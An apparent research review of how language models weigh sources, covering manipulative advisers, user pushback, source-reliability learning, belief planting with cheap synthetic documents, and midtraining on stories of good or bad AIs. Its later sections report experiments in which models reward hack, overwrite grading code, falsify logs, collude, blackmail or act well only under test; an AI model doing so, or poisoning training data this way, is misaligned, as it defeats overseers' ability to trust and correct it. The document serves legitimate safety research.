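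The researchers tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best offer among real listings that included a scam, or choose which code change would repair a security hole. GPT-5 played an outside adviser whose goal was hidden from the model being tested. It had the right answer and gave advice meant to steer that model either towards the answer or away from it.

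Without advice, the six models solved 67 to 74% of the tasks. Honest advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Models that did well on their own were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, but all six solved far fewer tasks with malicious advice.

The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When the researchers had them rate the proposed action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and honest ones 0.54. As with the YouTube sponsorships, the models didn't fully use this ability until a question prompted them to.

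A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points of the loss, and a program by Robinson and colleagues recovered 36. The program keeps the adviser's words away from the model's own decision. It extracts the suggested action, has the model rate that action separately, and raises or lowers an estimate of the adviser's usefulness based on the rating. When the adviser and the model disagree, the program follows the adviser only if this estimate exceeds the model's expected success rate without help. If the model alone succeeds 70% of the time and the estimate starts at 0.5, the program follows a single suggestion only if the model rates it about 0.9 or higher. The program protects well against dishonest advisers but often rejects good advice. With an honest adviser, it lowered success by 17 points, and the warning lowered it by 16.

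### Users who push back

A model that ignores everyone will resist bad advice, so a good test must also include people who are right. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) chose exam questions that a model always answered the same way, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then disagreed in the same words each time, pushing a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when the model was wrong.

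They measured each model's ability to tell users who are right from users who are wrong as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is how often the model gives way to a user who is right, *F* is how often it gives way to one who is wrong, and *z* converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A model that gives way 84% of the time when the user is right and 16% when the user is wrong scores about 2. One with rates of 90% and 80% scores about 0.4, even though it gives way more often. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave way in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong.

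Basta and colleagues varied what the user offered in support of the claim, including a claim of expertise, repetition or the title of a textbook, all of which take little effort to type. Naming a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way than plain disagreement did. It also made four worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, even though users who were right cited real textbooks and users who were wrong cited invented ones. A model that recognised the real books could have used them to do better.

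More forceful wording made only one model more likely to give way, and it made both GPT-6 models less likely to. Repeating the challenge also added little. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and correctness, the model was most likely to give way at the first challenge. This is partly because a conversation reaches a third challenge only if the model has held out twice.

The models did much better when the user needed something that was hard to fake. In a second experiment, they worked as customer-support agents and could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. A user who claimed to be a manager still couldn't write that message. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never changed the address, or claimed to have changed it, without valid confirmation. They also acted on at least 98% of valid requests. Llama was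 one of the five, although it had abandoned almost every correct exam answer. Ministral 3B did worst, breaking the rule 58 times, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

A clear rule about what counts as confirmation therefore protected models that were poor at judging people's claims, but no comparable rule exists for essays about the future. When the researchers told models to change an exam answer only for reasons that held up when rechecked, Llama gave in to false claims of authority 11% of the time instead of 97%. But it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%.

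### From the prompt to training

In these experiments, a model has to choose between texts that disagree, but in pretraining it only has to predict each one. A model that favours a government agency over an anonymous user in a prompt still learns from both in pretraining, and its choice doesn't show which would change its weights more.

The preferences must have come from training, but it is unclear how. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name occurred with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings, since Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Two models built on the same version of Llama but given different post-training also had markedly different preferences, so post-training can change which sources a model favours.

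Prompts also contain far less text than pretraining data, so two copies of a table can dominate a short prompt but would be negligible in pretraining. The effects may also last for different lengths of time, since models argued out of false claims gave them up more easily when Slocum and colleagues had planted the claims by prompt than by training. These experiments measured answers, recommendations and choices about products, exam questions and invented people, but didn't test whether reading about well-behaved AIs makes a model behave better.

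The fine-tuned Gemma model learned to give a table printed twice in its prompt little more weight than a table printed once. But this fix applies only to text the model reads in a prompt. If someone then trained it on two copies of a document, the second copy would still change its parameters.

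## Whether training teaches models to trust reliable sources

Every document in a training set changes a model's weights a little. The size and direction of the change could depend on the source, so that a model learns more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous post making the same claim. Some experiments have found this effect in models whose training data showed clearly which sources were reliable. But in another experiment, changing the apparent authority of thousands of documents did not affect how well the model learned their claims.

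### Tags with a good or bad record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. If Cleopatra's alias was "xyz", a training question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Separate documents, called definitions, linked aliases to names, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" was a tag that stood for the source. The tags were random strings, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them in pretraining.

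In the first stage, the model trained on questions, answers and definitions together. Definitions with one tag were always right, so if one identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag were always wrong, so one might identify "abc" as Socrates while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. Remembering a definition therefore helped the model predict other documents only if the definition had the reliable tag.

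In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, each carrying one of the two tags. All the definitions were accurate and there were no questions, so training did not reward treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the question asked only for the person's name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

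The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference to what the model learned. As the tags became more informative, the model favored definitions with the reliable tag more strongly. At 95%, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones and supported the true ones. The source's record had outweighed the direct evidence, so anyone able to forge the reliable tag could have planted false definitions.

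The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in other language models and in an image classifier, but it disappeared when the name didn't come last in the definition. Puzzlingly, when asked for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. On that test, it seems to have learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to favour the reliable one. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the new one.

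One possible mechanism is gradient alignment. The gradient of a document's error measures how that error changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If *g*_D is the gradient for a definition and *g*_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the error on the question by about −η(*g*_D · *g*_Q). Learning the definition therefore improves the answer when the two gradients point the same way, but has little effect when they are at right angles.

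After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of the matching questions, although the model had trained on neither. How training produced this alignment is less clear. One theory is that training on small random batches favours weights for which the gradients of different documents agree. Consistent with this, the effect weakened with larger batches, but the model's general performance also got worse.

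The model might also store definitions from the two sources differently and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. A simple version of this looks unlikely, because the researchers couldn't tell from the model's activity during an answer which tag the definition had come with. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result more abstractly, as using evidence scattered across many documents to infer which sources are reliable.

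### Two invented news sites

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots from two news sites, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, each agreeing with one of the two sites. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

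| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's answer about the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Always following the more reliable source maximizes accuracy, even if that source is right only 75% of the time. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it 92% of the time, which is closer to always following it than to following it 75% of the time. The model had learned a source's reputation from 40 examples, although there was little else to learn from such a small training set.

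The model only had to recall what a chatbot did. When Berglund and colleagues required it to behave as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive. So their experiment shows that a source's record can affect which claims a model repeats, but it doesn't show that the record affects the model's behavior.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers usually train models on the text of web pages without their addresses. Including the addresses would show which pages share a source, so a model could learn what each source is like.

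Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this idea on small models and artificial biographies. One eighth of the training text was "useful" and covered each person 100 times. The rest was "junk" about so many people that most appeared only once or never. The junk reduced the amount of useful information a model could store by a factor of up to 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography shrank that reduction to a factor of two, and with the token and 300 appearances per person, the reduction disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a label such as "wikipedia.org" and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

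But "useful" here meant frequently repeated. The junk biographies were too rare to learn, not false or careless. When the junk instead repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. A million generated pages with the same message would probably resemble the repeated biographies more than the junk, so this kind of learning gives no reason to expect models to ignore those pages.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of real web pages, putting each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. Its average score on ten benchmarks matched that of a model trained without the domains on 240 billion tokens.

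Putting a site's domain in the prompt also affected the model's answers. On one set of common-sense questions, the model got 60.9% right with the domain of the trivia site Fact Monster, 53.6% with that of the anonymous forum 4chan and 54.7% with no domain. It had learned what kind of text to expect from each site, much as a model trained without labels can learn to recognise kinds of authors.

This doesn't show that the model trusted some sites more than others during training. Random strings in place of the domains worked just as well, so the model didn't need the names' meanings. A model can still learn that a random string marks a reliable source, as Pythia did. But labels for a page's topic, such as "gaming forum", worked almost as well, and a topic is a poor guide to reliability. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or that the labels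 may simply have helped it organise the text, but their experiments don't settle which.

Later work supports the second explanation. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up pretraining but scores for educational quality did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were fine-grained enough. Whether a label helped apparently depended on how finely it divided the text, and a rough division into better and worse pages was not enough.

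Labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels made them worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. A model that usually sees the source named doesn't have to infer it from the wording as often. An unknown author who writes a careful essay depends on that inference, because her web address has no reputation.

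*The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models judge sources in a prompt, points to another obstacle. Models seldom see several documents on the same subject together during training, so they get little practice in comparing them. The paper suggests that capable models trained with source labels might learn to compare documents better.

### Forty thousand documents for one claim

Slocum and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against models learning to give reliable sources more weight. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim and also tested which properties of the documents made the model treat the claim as true.

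In one test, researchers had Claude make three new versions of a finished set of documents. One attributed the material to famous people and institutions, another attributed it to believable invented ones, and the third removed all names and signs of authority. The model being tested believed the claims equally in all three cases.

A fourth version replaced technical language with plain language, which lowered belief on some measures. The drop was largest on a test that used highly technical descriptions, which may have favoured a model trained on technical wording. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models learn more from text that sounds expert.

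Another test started with poor documents. They contradicted the intended story in places, referred to the claim vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine production, such as an unfilled "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with a different priority each time. The model's belief in the claim rose substantially when the revisions made the documents consistent with the story or stated the claim more directly. It rose much less when they made the documents realistic, although a human reader would probably stop trusting a news report that contained "[Name Here]".

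Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Further documents helped mainly with implausible claims and harder tests. The researchers also tested variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of a single text. When asked directly, models trained on paraphrases gave the false answer about as often as the others, but models trained on varied documents were much more likely to use the claim in tasks where it mattered only indirectly.

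Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, so each document cost a fifth of a cent or less. In this setting, very cheap text can implant a belief in a model. Slocum and colleagues did not compare these documents with careful human writing, which might have had the same effect with fewer documents.

The content of a claim mattered far more than who appeared to be making it. Before training, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions about each claim. Across 24 claims, that probability explained about 60% of the variation on most measures of belief. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Training also took more distinct documents to instill claims that contradicted basic knowledge. For one such claim, belief was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents,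 but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

### Documents that deny their own claims

A famous institution's name may not increase a model's belief in a claim, and an explicit warning often doesn't prevent belief. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents describing a claim as false often came to believe it. The effect appeared in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

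One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a 100-metre gold medal. When a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds asked who would win if they raced Sheeran, models trained on the denials still said Sheeran would win by a massive margin. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the models kept such beliefs even when the documents repeated the warning many times or attributed the claim to a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, worked better, but the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

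Labelling the claims as fiction didn't prevent this either. Gwern's account and the persona selection model both suggest that a fiction label should weaken a claim, so this result counts against them, at least for fine-tuning. Mayne and colleagues argue that training biases models towards representing claims as true. A model can learn a claim together with its denial, but that solution is unstable under further training.

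Some sources may still work as warnings. *gabeorosan's shortform* reports an informal follow-up in which models believed a claim significantly less if the text attributed the document to a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who denied the claim, but mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false. gabeorosan had expected models to respond better to framings that resemble what they saw in pretraining. If the result holds up, pretraining does teach models something about sources that affects their later learning. It would also fit the puzzling result with the third tag, since in both cases a cue reduced learning from a suspect text but didn't increase learning from a good one. However, the conspiracy website should also have been a familiar cue, and it didn't stop the models from believing the claims.

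It is uncertain whether future models will be as easy to persuade. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Negation Neglect* argued that document training is less likely to keep working if it works for such surprising reasons. But so far, Slocum and colleagues have found that the method becomes more effective as models get larger.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim written between two special markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false claims, and put the relevant claim between the markers before each document. They then tested it on claims that weren't in the training data.

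An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. In a separate test with 40 claims, increasing the number of documents per claim from 100 to 500 had less effect, raising the rate only from 28% to 32%.

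The trained model could apply claims that contradicted what it had learned before. When the text between the markers claimed that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model calculated that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into words to look for signs of disbelief. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the original model processed a false claim between the markers. In the trained model, they were no more prominent for a false claim than for a true one.

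The markers worked like a source with a perfect record, because every training document agreed with the claim that preceded it. The more confirmed claims the model was trained on, the more readily it accepted new ones. This is the same kind of learning as with the reliable tag, but it involved many more documents and had a much larger effect. It also had little to do with truth, since most of the claims were false and were confirmed only by documents generated to match them.

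The belief was shallower than after training on documents about a single claim, and less likely to persist when a user insisted that authoritative references contradicted it. It also depended partly on how the claims were written. For claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 16% after training on 100 claims and 60% after 4,000, well below the rates for claims from the researchers' own generator. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims, but no more than 20% of the time without citing the prompt. It was mostly following its prompt rather than treating the claims as its own knowledge.

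### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the model could learn about a source during training and in whether the sources disagreed.

| Experiment | Did the cue predict accuracy or agreement in the training data? | Did sources contradict each other on the tested claims? | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues: random tags | Yes | No | Small |
| Berglund and colleagues: two news sites | Yes, except at 50% | Yes | Large |
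| Sutradhar and Roger: markers in the prompt | Yes, always | No | Large |
| Slocum and colleagues: famous, invented or no authorities | No | No | None found |

The cue mattered only where it had predicted something across many examples, though the measures aren't comparable enough for a precise ranking. In the documents of Slocum and colleagues, a famous university and an invented one supported the same claim equally. As in the earlier example with careful and careless authors, recognising a source improves prediction only if different sources lead to different text. Here they didn't, so distinguishing the two universities didn't improve the model's predictions. Any preference for the famous one would have had to come from pretraining.

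Pretraining may not have created such a preference, or training on 40,000 documents could have hidden its effect. Belief in most of the plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, so a respected name could add little. A better test would use perhaps 2,000 documents, when belief is only starting to emerge, and check whether documents with respected authorities have more effect. If they don't, that would be much stronger evidence that authority doesn't affect what models learn.

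The stage of training matters too. Slocum and colleagues started with a finished chat model and made the synthetic documents half of its further training. Five million tokens are a large share of a fine-tuning run but less than a millionth of the pretraining data of a model like Olmo 3. Pretraining data also contain far more disagreement, so learning which sources tend to be right is more useful there, and there are more examples to learn it from. The studies of web addresses come closest to this setting, but they measured general performance rather than which of two conflicting claims a model believed.

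The false claims were probably easier to plant because no other text competed with them. Only Llama's existing knowledge contradicted them, and where that knowledge was strong, the new beliefs were brittle. Berglund and colleagues had two news sites disagree about every chatbot, so the model could give only one site's answer. Such disagreement forces a choice between sources, but it isn't necessary, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found their small effect without it.

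### Claims that nothing can yet contradict

Slocum and colleagues planted some claims about supposed events after the model's knowledge ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. These were the planted claims closest to forecasts, and the model had read nothing that contradicted them. In a strict test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between the model's internal activity for planted falsehoods and for true statements. They could identify most of the planted falsehoods this way, but none of the supposed recent events. The documents were only part of the reason, because the model already treated many of these claims as plausible before it was trained on the documents.

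By contrast, when Sutradhar and Roger put claims in a prompt, their model was least likely to adopt those about events after its knowledge ended. They think this is because it knew nothing about the events and so attributed the claims to the prompt. A model might likewise treat a forecast as the essay's prediction when it reads the essay in a prompt, but come to expect the same outcome itself after training on thousands of documents that assume it.

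Real forecasts about AI compete with more conflicting claims than the invented events did. People have published many incompatible predictions about 2040, and the training data contain no outcome to settle them. A source can build a track record only on subjects where other text confirms or contradicts it, such as past events and technical facts. That record could then affect how much a model learns from the source's forecasts. In the second stage with Pythia, the tags affected learning from new definitions even without any questions to confirm them. If careful writing tends to be right on subjects that can be checked, a model might also learn more from a careful forecast. No experiment has tested this with writing style as the cue and forecasts as the claims.

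Such a record could also mislead a model, because a site that reports accurately on last year's computer chips may be no better than others at predicting the next 15 years. The model could still give the site's forecasts more weight, just as Pythia absorbed false definitions from a source that was usually right.

At 40,000 tokens, the year-long essay is also only one twenty-fifth of the million tokens at which planted beliefs started to appear in these experiments. That was in fine-tuning, where supporting documents made up half the data. If other people reviewed, summarised and disputed the essay, its ideas would reach the model in many more forms, and in the experiments variety helped models use a claim in new contexts.

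Careful writing may even be at a disadvantage. The most effective synthetic documents agreed with one another and stated their claim directly, while a good essay about the future covers several outcomes and how uncertain they are. If training weakens the effect of these qualifications, as it does with denials, an essay that describes a disaster in detail to argue that it is unlikely could make a model predict the disaster. Mayne and colleagues tested training sets built around particular claims rather than single essays in a large collection, so nobody has measured whether this happens.

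## Training experiments with mass-produced stories about AI

The planted claims about cakes and gravity were about the world outside the model. Tice and colleagues tested whether generated text can also change what a model does when it is the AI in the situation. They trained small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and tested each model on their two-option dilemmas.

### Fifteen million documents

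Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 to train. The researchers trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model used this text unchanged. For a second model, they removed every document that matched a long list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the total, and repeated some of the remaining pages to fill the gap. The other two models used all the ordinary text plus generated documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of their tokens. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

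The documents were based on dilemmas from the test itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had written 2,671 of the test's dilemmas from essays, podcasts and research posts about the risks of AI. For each of these dilemmas, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the good option, and about as many in which it takes the bad one. The documents were written as research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, film plots and passages of science fiction, and they explained why the AI rejected the alternative. In total, the 14.9 million documents contained 11 billion tokens.

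The documents came from cheap models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. A billion tokens from the two commercial models cost about $500, so an average document cost less than a twentieth of a cent. One model's share was 5.5 billion tokens, which would cost under $3,000 at that rate and is as much text as 137,000 essays of 30,000 words.

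The same prompt produced both sets of documents, with the chosen and rejected actions swapped. Like Silverbook's novels, neither set was evidence about how AIs behave, so any effect on a model must have had another cause, such as imitation.

### From 45% to 9%

The baseline model chose the bad option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained without text about AI, 51% for the model trained with added stories of bad AIs, and 9% for the model trained with added stories of good AIs. This is the strongest evidence that mass-produced text can change a model's disposition, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions.

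A model that guesses would pick the bad option 50% of the time, and so would a model that always picks the answer printed first, because the researchers tested both answer orders. The baseline's 45% is therefore close to guesswork, and that model also had the strongest tendency to favour one position. The 51% is also close to chance, so it isn't a sign of a villainous character, but a model can't get down to 9% by guessing.

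The drop from 45% to 31% supports Turner's worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, but doesn't show which of the removed texts were responsible. The list of forbidden terms included "HAL 9000", the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and ordinary technical vocabulary such as "transformer". Filtering on these terms removed careful research essays, pulp fiction and a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. Some of the gap may also come from the baseline's tendency to choose answers by their position, which pulls its score towards 50%.

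To check that the models hadn't just memorised answers, Tice and colleagues also tested them on 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they had generated no documents. On these, the stories of good AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the stories of bad AIs left it at 40%. The effect of the good stories therefore carried over to new questions, though not very different ones, because Claude had written both sets of questions in the same format and about many of the same risks.

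The questions are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 picked the bad option less than 1% of the time when acting as a helpful assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The researchers chose obvious questions because their own models were too weak for long tasks with tools.

### What happened to the novels

Tice and colleagues also tested Silverbook's idea. They thank his team for supplying stories, and one of their alternative collections matches his novels. It contains 5,219 public-domain stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind AI written in. Another, which resembles his second project, contains 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with a newly invented name. The researchers added each collection during midtraining to a model that had been trained on no other text about AI.

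They describe the results as negative. The short documents worked far better, reducing the rate of choosing the bad option to 2% in the same kind of model. The stories about the invented being did somewhat better when the prompt identified the model as one, and the model then chose the bad option less often than the baseline. But the baseline was trained on ordinary text about AI, and removing that text already lowers the rate.

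The novels fell short even though they came to about 880 million tokens, against 500 million for the short documents in midtraining. The short documents also included film plots and science fiction, so fiction as such wasn't the obstacle. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, while the short documents cover only what an AI did and why. The novels also seldom put their AIs in high-stakes situations like those in the test, and a small model may be unable to generalize from a story about a loyal companion on a raft to a decision about copying its own weights.

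This result counts against the simple volume view, under which the novels should have helped in proportion to their length. It doesn't support Gwern's expectation that mass-produced stories would have little effect either, because the short documents cost less per item and were just as artificial. The important difference between the two collections was how directly they described the conduct in the test.

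### What post-training left

All models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also made versions in which the generated documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a final stage equal to 1% of a model's training before post-training. These versions used about 500 million generated tokens, a tenth as many as the first models. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option on the questions with corresponding documents.

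| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad AIs, final stage only | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
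| Good AIs, final stage only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Stories of good AIs still made a large difference after post-training, although some of the gain was lost. Tice and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch in the post-training data, whose safety examples dealt mainly with harmful requests from users and not with deception or power-seeking by the AI. Before post-training, documents that came late in training had more effect, even though there were far fewer of them. The rows marked "throughout" come closest to a story on the open web.

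The effect also persisted after harmless training. When the researchers trained the finished models on another 1.9 million conversations, about programming and multiple-choice questions, the rates hardly changed. But after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four main models began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The model trained on the good-AI stories was no better protected than the others. It proposed "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

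Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training on the stories also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points. The post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on hard problems that the AI Futures Project emphasizes.

### An earlier test with documents about cheating

The AI Futures Project relied on an older experiment at Anthropic, which looked at behaviour more directly. In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained several unfinished Claude models on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents (150 million tokens) described a Claude that reward hacks, and the other (92 million tokens) described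 a Claude that never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it.

A small model called Haiku cheated on 4.1% of tasks before this training, 7.2% after the first set and 2.9% after the second. On programming problems where it could overwrite the code that graded its answers, it tried to do so 0.09% of the time after the first set, up from 0.02%. Realistic post-training reduced such attempts to about zero and removed nearly all the added deception. Milder effects, such as agreeing with a user's politics, sometimes remained but were weaker.

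One result suggests that the effect of training documents can persist even when it is hard to see. Hu and colleagues trained some models further, until they showed very little interest in reward, then trained them in an artificial environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those previously trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often. The models are now old, and the researchers presented the work as preliminary. It is now mainly useful as an early example of a pattern in later studies, where documents have a clear effect that shrinks once developers train the model on conduct.

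### The same documents in a larger model

A year later, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested the documents of Tice and colleagues on a more capable model in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), trained another on as many about bad AIs, and gave a third neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions that require reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

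On the original two-option questions, the copy trained on good-AI documents did best and the one trained on bad-AI documents did worst, as expected. The differences between copies were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose well far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, so they had less room to improve.

This order did not hold in conversation. The tests included a blackmail scenario, questions about the model's goals, and real ChatGPT conversations in which models tend to deceive. The copies trained on good-AI and bad-AI documents scored about the same on all but two tests. The good-AI copy did better on the blackmail scenario, and the bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither set.

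The researchers also tested the copies on tasks that involved using tools. Some tasks offered a chance to break a rule secretly or underperform on purpose. Others were programming problems with no honest solution, so a copy could pass only by cheating. The good-AI copy behaved best when it could falsify a log or collude with another agent, and worst when it had to check a long document. Averaged over all these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

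The result seriously weakens the case that mass-produced stories will make a capable agent trustworthy. It is weaker evidence that such stories have no effect, because they still affected the answers to similar questions after reinforcement learning, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### When stories of bad AIs help

Models trained on stories about bad AIs sometimes behaved better than models trained on no stories. This happened in the chat tests at OpenAI and in the original study, where the model given such stories throughout training scored 27% after post-training, compared with 35% for the baseline.

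OpenAI offers salience as a possible explanation. A document about an AI that deceives its overseers has to explain what deception, oversight and honest alternatives are. A model that has learned these distinctions may later need fewer examples to learn good conduct, whether the AI in the story behaved well or badly. This fits the original study fairly well, because its post-training included safety examples. It fits OpenAI's own experiment less well, because its later training consisted of mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no examples of good conduct.

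Greater salience also can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of bad-AI documents raised the final rate to 45% or 46% when the model was trained on them late. In the model trained on them throughout, the rate fell sharply near the start of midtraining, well before any post-training, even though bad-AI documents were as common as before. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up and have no clear explanation.

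The documents might also have taught the models to recognise tests. Many of the dilemmas involve monitors, evaluators and traps that researchers set for an AI, so stories based on them describe what a safety test looks like. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. OpenAI lists this as a possibility for later experiments to check.

A later experiment deliberately used text about misbehaving AIs as protection. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker for a "quarantine" setting. They trained an open model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave in that setting and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, using a prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without the marker.

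The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On a range of other tests, it behaved badly 17% of the time, compared with 41% for the other model. So stories of misbehaving AIs can limit later damage if they tie the misbehaviour to a setting that the model won't be in when people use it. But the effect was not reliable in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the quarantine ones brought back some of the bad behaviour. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was meant to give harmful advice worked at least as well. The documents in the other two studies didn't tie misbehaviour to such a setting, so this mechanism can't directly explain their results.

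It is also unclear whether removing bad examples helps. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In a discussion of the paper, the researchers report that filtering out harmful content consistently made their models less safe. Tice and colleagues saw an improvement from filtering, but they removed text about AI, not harmful text in general. One possible explanation is that a model that has never read about cruelty may be worse at avoiding it, whereas removing text about AI leaves fewer examples of villainous AI to copy.

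### A few contrary examples

A small amount of post-training can erase the effect of a great deal of text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They generated one set of documents about clerks who follow a Charter meant to share the work fairly, and another about clerks who always hire the cheapest crew. They then trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other.

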